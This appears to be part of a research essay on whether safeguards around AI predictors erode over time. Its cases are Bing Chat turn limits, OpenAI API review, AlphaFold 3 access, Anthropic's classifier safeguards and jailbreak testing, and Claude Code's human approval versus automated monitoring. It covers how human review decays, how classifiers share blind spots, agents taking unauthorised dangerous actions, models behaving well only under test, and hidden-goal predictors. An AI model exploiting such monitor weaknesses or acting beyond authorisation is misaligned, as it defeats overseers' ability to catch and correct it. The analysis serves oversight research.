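| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

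The daily limit also stood at 100 for a time from 24 February. Both limits rose sixfold in 15 weeks.

Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing and Edge* explains the first increase. A handful of long chats had confused the model, and the company's internal tests did not typically include such chats. Users had since asked for longer chats, and the company's data showed that six turns per chat and 60 per day would cover most people's normal use. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash against the limits on social media. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) quotes Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi giving an engineering reason for the March increase, that steady progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand the test.

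The engineering work may well have justified the later increases. Microsoft had introduced the limits as a quick fix for a specific fault, and its engineers were working on that fault. The company raised the limits in steps, so it could have stopped if the strange replies came back. Users would also have noticed them, since news outlets soon report on a chatbot that insults people.

The first increase is harder to defend. Microsoft made it within days, while still working out how to bring back longer chats responsibly, and announced at the same time that it planned to raise the daily limit to 100. Its data on normal use showed how many people the limit annoyed but not how often a sixth turn went wrong. The increase eroded the safeguard, though only very slightly, by one turn. Microsoft's public explanations for the later increases included no error rate and no threshold that would have stopped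 them, so outsiders cannot tell whether those increases were based on evidence. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) gives usability as the reason for the gradual increases.

By June the session limit was also restricting users much less. Microsoft had told Prakash in February that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, which is about seven turns if the count includes both sides. A limit of five turns interrupted many ordinary conversations, but few would have reached 30. Digital Trends reports that the company was meanwhile adding the chatbot to Skype and the Windows taskbar, which could increase total output even if each user's limit stayed the same.

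### How OpenAI opened up GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI put on sale in 2020, was closer to a predictor than Bing Chat because it continued whatever text a user typed. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that a scaffold or further training can easily make it goal-directed.

OpenAI began with a private beta for approved customers and uses. Developers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked them how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how they would deal with misuse. OpenAI thought features such as human review and limits on the length of inputs and outputs could make an application safer. Packt's *Going live*, part of a guide for developers, explains that the review applied to any application with more than five users, including the developer's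 colleagues.

OpenAI had both safety and commercial motives for these rules. It wanted to stop spam, harassment and disinformation, and it argued that selling access through its own servers let it cut off harmful uses later, which it could not do after releasing the model itself. But the first reason it gave for selling access was that the revenue would help pay for its research.

Limits on individual applications did little to restrain total output. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Developers also looked for ways to fit larger jobs into small requests. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked about a 150-token input limit (roughly 110 words) and came away thinking that OpenAI might approve an application that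 split a 600-token paragraph into four requests.

OpenAI then removed the access rules in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, crediting progress with safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It kept reviewing applications for another year. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that developers no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from 9 November. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the end of the review among changes made after customer feedback, and said that better automated monitoring had made it possible.

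TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train* reports that a spokesperson gave a further reason: the company had approved the overwhelming majority of applications anyway. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an effective review might also produce a high approval rate by discouraging developers from proposing anything OpenAI would reject. The review was also there for the few bad applications, and the approval rate doesn't measure how much harm they would have done.

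OpenAI would have had better evidence if it had run both systems together for a few months and counted how many of the rejected applications the monitoring would have caught. It gave no such figure in its announcements. It did describe a real replacement, though, and monitoring can catch a developer who describes a harmless application and then builds a different one. TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI faced growing pressure to make a profit and that automated checks would let it approve more developers.

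Monitoring acts later than the review it replaced, because it finds a harmful application by looking at its traffic once the application is running. That may be good enough for spam, where most of the harm comes from volume, but not for an answer that does serious damage the first time someone uses it.

### AlphaFold 3 and the scientists' protest

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. It does not converse with users or carry out tasks for them, so it is a clear example of a pure predictor. When *Nature* published its paper in May 2024, DeepMind offered a web server instead of the code. The GGR Newsletter reports a hard limit of ten predictions a day. The server was for non-commercial use only. It also restricted which ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) users could ask about, so scientists could not use it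 to predict how a protein would behave with a potential drug.

People gave different reasons for these limits. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes *Nature* as saying that it considers biosecurity, the risk that someone could use biology to cause harm, in its decisions about code. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave this reason. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind said it was balancing access for researchers against commercial interests. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs, so a commercial motive could easily explain the restriction on ligands without biosecurity.

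GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that they could not test or reproduce the results. *Nature* had offered pseudocode, an outline of the program in ordinary language, but the signatories said it would take months to turn this into working code. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. DeepMind still required users to apply for the model's parameters, the numbers it had learned in training. Tom (2024) wrote in a mailing list post that approval took two to three days.

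The limit of ten predictions a day lasted about six months for scientists who have the code and the parameters, because they can now run as many as their computers allow. The ban on commercial use stayed. The protest was about reproducibility and provided no evidence on whether unrestricted predictions were dangerous. Losing the daily limit eroded a safeguard if biosecurity was part of the reason for the limits. If the reason was purely commercial, DeepMind gave up only a business advantage.

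In this case, commercial pressure favored closed access, and the people who forced the system open were mostly academics who wanted to use it for free. A company may therefore keep a limit because it protects revenue, but such a limit only helps safety when commercial and safety interests coincide. One company also cannot keep a capability scarce for long. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes an open rival that appeared in 2025.

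### From 50 partners to general release in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. It did so explicitly for safety reasons, because the model was very good at finding security flaws, which defenders could repair and attackers could exploit. Mythos is an agent, so this case is evidence about access limits but not about predictors.

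Anthropic widened access quickly. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which adds safeguards to the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

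Most of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. Anthropic said the fallback occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

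Anthropic published more evidence for this change than Microsoft or OpenAI had for theirs. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. One outside partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The accompanying system card concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

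9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reports that the 2 June expansion came one day after Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public. Safeguards that did not exist on 2 June were ready by 9 June, though Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months and had doubled the number of staff on them in the month before launch. Commercial motives probably affected how fast it moved, but for misuse this was closer to justified relaxation than to erosion, because tests came before the release and new safeguards had replaced the old limit. However, Anthropic had not published a score that Fable 5 needed to reach, so nobody outside could tell how bad a result would have delayed the launch.

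Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak was not a good enough reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Withdrawing Mythos Preview in April would have affected only about 50 organisations.

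Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had found that much weaker models could discover the same flaws, so the danger from this jailbreak may have been small. Still, the episode shows that a company can tighten a limit after millions of people have started using its product, at least under government pressure.

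The narrower limit, on access to the model without its full safeguards, has lasted longer. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available inside a security product and would soon be in partners' tools. In November, its successor, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to organisations Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic thus opened the model to everyone for most purposes but limited its most dangerous capabilities to a growing group of approved users.

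A smaller safeguard has begun to loosen before its replacement is ready, which looks more like erosion. In June Anthropic required all customers of Mythos-class models to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It later planned a replacement that would monitor the data on customers' own systems. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that until the replacement is available, some security customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it. These are vetted organisations, so the added risk may be low.

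This evidence is mainly about misuse. The classifiers are designed to detect people who want to do harm, and testing whether strangers can get past them reveals little about what the model would do if it had its own goals. Anthropic also ran an automated assessment of the model's own behaviour and found about as little misconduct as in Opus 4.8, but a model that behaved well only during tests could have produced the same result.

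### LawZero's plan for public access

LawZero has set out terms for public access to Scientist AI before it has a product to sell. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access must be restricted but hope that fact mode and the ban on questions about agents will be enough to safeguard a public version.

Setting terms in advance is better than lifting a limit when customers complain. But both constraints limit only what people ask, not who asks or how often. A million members of the public asking 100 yes-or-no questions a day would together receive 12.5 megabytes of answers a day. Even if every user obeyed both constraints, a Predictor with hidden goals would have a thousand times as many people to influence as in the earlier example.

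The ban on questions about agents would also be hard to keep, because much of what customers want to predict depends on what people do. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" as an example of a useful question for Scientist AI. The answer depends on how drivers, companies and voters respond. A filter that applied the ban literally would reject the question. To allow it, the filter would need some other way to distinguish it from a question about what an expert chemist would do. The water company would have the same problem when it asked how much water its customers will use in a heatwave.

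## Does human review last when the volume of answers grows?

Human review takes new work for every answer, unlike a cap on length or a list of approved users, so it costs more as people use a predictor more. A company can lose this safeguard in two ways. Reviewers can keep approving answers but stop catching errors, or the company can hand the reviewing to a machine, often because it has noticed that its reviewers no longer catch much.

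### How many reviewers it takes

The arithmetic is simple:

reviewers needed = answers per day × minutes per check ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day

Suppose a chemist at the water company needs six minutes to check a dose properly and can spend six hours a day on these checks.

| How the company uses the predictor | Answers per day | Chemists needed | Time per answer with two chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
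| A few questions at one plant | 20 | 1, part-time | 36 minutes |
| A new dose every hour at 50 plants | 1,200 | 20 | 36 seconds |
| A new dose every five minutes at 50 plants | 14,400 | 240 | 3 seconds |

No water company will hire 240 chemists to check every dose. It could have two chemists check a random sample of 120 answers a day. That would almost certainly turn up a fault that affects one answer in 20, but any particular bad answer would have only a 1 in 120 chance of being checked. Sampling can therefore catch ordinary errors, but it would probably miss a single misleading answer given when it matters most.

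*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If each change took a reviewer ten minutes, Anthropic would have needed about 70 full-time reviewers in May and more than 830 in September.

### Clicking "approve"

The best data on reviewer fatigue come from Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code is an agent, but until recently users had to approve most commands before it ran them, much as a chemist might have to approve each dose.

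Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on larger, less frequent questions. But many have stopped answering the small ones. By June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

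Part of the trouble is that the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not told the user enough. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script, for example, approves whatever the script contains without seeing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

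Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

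The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but if hasty testers got through more requests, they would make up a larger share of the later results, which may account for some of the fall.

The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. The commands were also the kind that auto mode is designed to block. And Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and reports that teams using auto mode finish about 25 per cent more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude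 Code* (2026) he points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Still, even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own machines, they would miss more than half.

A smaller experiment had a different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions for them, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Yan compared the standing rules with each of the other two arrangements. Together, those comparisons imply that people who approved each action blocked about 5.6 percentage points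 more overreach than the model review did. With so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance, but people clearly did not do far worse than the model.

The difference probably has to do with volume and how rare the bad actions were. Yan's participants saw 18 requests, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal, so reading each one was worthwhile. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. People reviewing a good predictor's answers would be in a similar position to Anthropic's testers. As the predictor improved, they would find problems less often, and most would stop looking carefully.

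### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

An earlier study suggests that some of what looks like lost review is a change in how people review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

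Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the work and step in. This makes sense for programming, where an expert can often see that work is going wrong and undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives a reason for caution, since tired people would also switch off approval requests. Experienced and new users also differ in more than experience. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing to trust the tool from the start.

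The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns pass without stepping in. Anthropic estimated that, for developers who build their own products on Claude, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex.

Interruption is also a poor substitute for reviewing a predictor's answers. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a long job, but a predictor's answer comes all at once. By the time anyone sees that a forecast was wrong, people may already have acted on it. Interruption could work for the water company if it had a chlorine sensor downstream of the pump and time to shut the valve, but it would not work for a forecast about a new drug.

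### Experts who follow advice without noticing

Giving reviewers more time per answer would not solve everything. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts about an hour to work through one problem with Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate the benefits of an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

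The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time; if its advice had had no effect, the figure would have been 50 per cent. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts made no mistake by following the agent. The trial measured the agent's influence and did not directly measure how many errors experts would catch. It was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the trial's researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But details of the analysis are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

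The result matters for predictors because reviewers often can't look up the answers to the questions people most want to ask. A chemist can compare a chlorine dose with last year's, but an official who asks whether a policy will cut emissions has to weigh one plausible argument against another, and may end up with whichever one the system supplied. A probability without an explanation is less persuasive than an agent that argues its case, but it is also harder to check. A company that adds explanations to help its reviewers therefore also gives the system more ways to influence them.

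### How an automated check became the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explained that users were approving 93 per cent of requests and that some had turned the checks off completely. Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, and sends riskier ones to a classifier, which decides whether to block them. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions.

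Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had done something dangerous that the user had not authorised, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode might be a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully, and called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

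Five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen otherwise. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes the classifier as a second model that reviews actions "instead of you". Users can still switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code does so automatically if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress.

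Besides the results from paid testers, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged to justify the change. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and helped reduce its miss rate on them from 12 to 7 per cent.

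For ordinary programming mistakes, this looks more like justified relaxation than erosion. The evidence came before the change, which users can reverse, and something replaced the human reviewer. The October extension has less support, because the published data cover only Claude Code, and a bad email is harder to take back than a bad edit to a file.

Another problem is the standard used to judge whatever replaces human review. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, which is a fair question for a company whose users have already stopped reading them. But anyone who adds human review to a predictor as a fallback limit is counting on a careful reviewer. If review decays and the company then compares its replacement with the decayed version, each step can look like an improvement while protection falls below the level assumed in the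 original safety case. NASA's engineers lost their safety margin in a similar way when they judged each burned seal against the last one.

Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code, and Wang and colleagues explain that the team has moved most code review to machines. Several copies of Claude look for bugs in each change, others vote on the findings, and a classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need human approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author of the change.

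The team tracks whether this works by counting the changes it later has to undo. From June to September, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by over 40 per cent. The figure covers only faults that somebody noticed, but it is still a better check than most companies have on their reviewers. The drawback is that people know less about their own system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the code in their head. That would make a return to human review slow.

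### Insurance claims and X-rays

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, described software that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used to review claims. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. When they didn't match, it passed the claim to a doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

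Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software did not use AI and simply matched codes on common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, though a patient might still get the bill. Cigna may well be right about the technology, but a doctor's signature was supposed to mean that the doctor had made a judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that in 1.2 seconds.

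UnitedHealth, another large insurer, used a true predictor called nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth said that the tool only guided staff and did not decide coverage. If STAT's account is correct, human reviewers could still disagree with the predictor, but would miss their targets if they did so often. This pressure to agree is stronger than fatigue, and no change to the software would remove it.

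Breast cancer screening shows that a hospital can reduce human review safely. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with using an AI model to score each mammogram for risk, then having one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with the AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that the AI system cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

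The hospitals still had a person read every image, but used the AI to decide which images should get a second reading. They could also count the cancers that radiologists missed, because these usually become apparent within a few years. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim in 1.2 seconds learns of the error only if the patient appeals.

Computer assistance does not always improve human readings. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an earlier generation of computer aids. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. The Swedish result comes from one AI model and one way of dividing the work, so a hospital that changed either would need new evidence.

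### What the law requires

Laws could keep human review in place when a company would prefer to drop it. The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in.

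The word "alone" leaves a loophole, because a company could have someone sign each decision without reading it. European data protection authorities say that a token signature doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A probability can therefore count as a decision even when a person at another company formally makes the final choice.

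Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its version by replacing the general restriction with permission to automate most significant decisions, provided that people are told about the decisions, can contest them and can ask for a human to intervene. The tighter restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act also put into law the principle that human involvement must be "meaningful", which makes token review harder to defend. But for most decisions, it lets organisations wait to involve a human until someone complains, which many people never do.

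The EU's AI Act covers more than decisions about individuals. Its high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, so it could apply to the chlorine predictor. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every output, although it generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification.

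These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but during that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The lack of standards was a reason to wait, but it did not show that people can do without oversight, so the delay is a small example of a safeguard eroding before it took effect.

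None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could train its chemists, give them full authority to overrule the predictor, and still send them 14,400 answers a day.

### When AI reviews AI

There is a strong case for using an automated reviewer to catch mistakes. It doesn't get tired, it can read every answer, and in Anthropic's test it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Requiring human approval in such a setting could mean accepting more harm just to have a person sign off.

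Human review was also meant to be a fallback in case the predictor has goals of its own. A reviewer can serve that purpose only if it doesn't share the predictor's fault. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model that checks the work of another Claude model. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, hidden instructions from an attacker, and a goal of its own. It tuned the classifier to the first two, because it had real examples of them, and reported not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice.

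Anthropic made the classifier more independent by giving it the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which therefore can't sway its decision. The analysts in the trial had no such protection, and neither does a chemist who reads the predictor's reasons before forming an opinion. In this respect, the automated check is more independent than many human reviewers. But hiding the explanations doesn't remove any blind spots the two models share because they were trained on similar data in similar ways.

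There is a little evidence of such blind spots. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In the developer's own records, a different AI model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's logs, and another look by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the second model was clearly useful, since it found serious problems in over half of the changes Claude had approved.

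Anthropic's figures for the paid testers suggest that the dangerous commands a machine misses are also harder for people to recognise. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, the testers should have stopped about 13.6 per cent of those, or 16, but they stopped six. Adding the testers to auto mode would have cut the misses only from 116 to 110, which helps explain why a company would decide that the human check is not worth its cost.

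That calculation assumes the classifier works as intended. If a bad training run gave the predictor and its reviewer the same hidden goal, the 89 per cent figure would no longer apply, and human review would be the only check left. LawZero's guardrail is the clearest case of this weakness, because it relies on the same Predictor whose answers it screens. A reviewing model from another company, trained on different data, would be a better second check, although most large models learn from much of the same text. A company that replaces its chemists with a copy of the predictor may well catch more bad doses, but it should no longer count review as protection against a predictor with goals of its own.

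## Does a rule against connecting the predictor to tools last?

A no-actuator rule needs no extra staff as the number of answers grows, so it looks easier to keep than human review. Breaking it also seems to take a deliberate act, such as writing code that links the predictor to a pump. But a company can keep the rule only if it knows what counts as an actuator, which is less obvious for software than for pumps.

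### What counts as an actuator

The predictor has an actuator if a different answer from it would have changed something outside the system before any person made a decision about that change.

| How people use the predictor | Actuator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist reads a forecast and sets the dose | No | The chemist can refuse |
| A forecast of what readers will click on sets the order of a news feed | Yes | The ranking changes what people see before anyone decides anything |
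| A fraud score blocks a payment automatically | Yes | The payment fails, and a person looks into it only if the shopper complains |
| The predictor writes a web search and sends it | Yes, a weak one | The search terms reach another company's computer |
| Separate code reads the answer and calls a tool | Yes | A different answer would have led to a different call |
| Separate code restarts the predictor every night | No | The restart happens whatever the predictor answers |

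Blocking a payment affects the shopper, even if it seems cautious, and a predictor with a hidden goal could choose whom to block. The code also lets through every payment with a low score, so the predictor could get a payment approved by scoring it dishonestly low. The same is true of LawZero's guardrail.

A web search can carry a message out through its search terms, even though it seems only to collect information. A company could avoid this by giving the predictor a stored copy of the web.

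Navigation apps are the hardest case for this rule. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his model of a safe "tool" AI. It scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, replies that so many drivers follow the directions that the app changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. The app still has no actuator, because each driver decides whether to follow it, even where nearly everyone does so out of habit.

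### Why tools might turn into agents

Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action that scores best. The tool then displays the result, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what the software does with the result, so he expected that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. But the same separation makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, because a programmer only has to replace the code that displays the answer with code that acts on it.

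Gwern argues that people will make this change for two reasons: agents are worth more money, and they will become more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument begins with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. Suppose the water company's predictor takes one minute to recommend a dose and the chemist takes six minutes to check it. Making the predictor instantaneous would cut the total from seven minutes to six, whereas removing the chemist would cut it to one. If people account for a share *h* of the time, improving the machine can never speed up the whole process by more than

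1 ÷ *h*

which here is 7/6, or about 1.17 times. As the machine gets faster, *h* rises towards one, and the human step becomes the main obstacle to going any faster.

The arithmetic is sound, but it matters only where speed is valuable. A trading firm that needs a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The water company gains much less from skipping that approval, because the right dose of chlorine rarely changes within six minutes. A drug company gains almost nothing, because a day spent reviewing the forecast makes little difference to clinical trials that take years.

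Gwern also argues that people working with programs eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

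Chess is an unusually favourable example because every game has a clear result and a program can practise millions of times. Gwern's other example, aviation, is weaker. He doubts that human pilots make flying safer overall, since human error causes most accidents, but accident records leave out the failures that pilots caught. The European research on single-pilot flying also found no adequate replacement for the second pilot.

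Finally, Gwern says people want results, not advice. A driver wants directions only in order to arrive. This is true of many products, but a minister who asks whether a policy will cut emissions does not want the system to enact it. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to continue.

### Do agents become more intelligent?

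The second argument would matter even to a company that did not care about speed. Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The agent can do whatever the tool does because it can always choose to only answer questions. The proof compares the best possible systems and does not consider safety, and an agent that could limit itself to answering questions may not do so.

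Gwern also lists ways that taking actions helps a system learn. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from, or it can help design its successor. These are actions in Gwern's broad sense, but most happen inside the computer and involve no actuator. For example, a company can give its predictor more time to compute an answer to a hard question without connecting it to any tools.

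Experiments are the exception. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Scientist AI does not perform experiments and has no goal of learning more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, it averages over both, whereas a system that could run an experiment to decide between them would soon learn more.

Yoshua Bengio answered this objection in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast. He separated making the best prediction from existing data from choosing which data to collect next. A good predictor can help with the second task by estimating information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty:

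information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the experiment

Two equally likely theories leave one bit of uncertainty. An experiment that is certain to distinguish them removes all of it, while one that would give the same result under both removes none. The predictor can rank experiments this way, and people can perform them.

If people run the experiments, the predictor gets the same results, but later. Much of the argument about intelligence then becomes the argument about speed. The delay is still a serious drawback in fields such as programming, where an agent can run thousands of experiments in a day, but it matters less in medicine.

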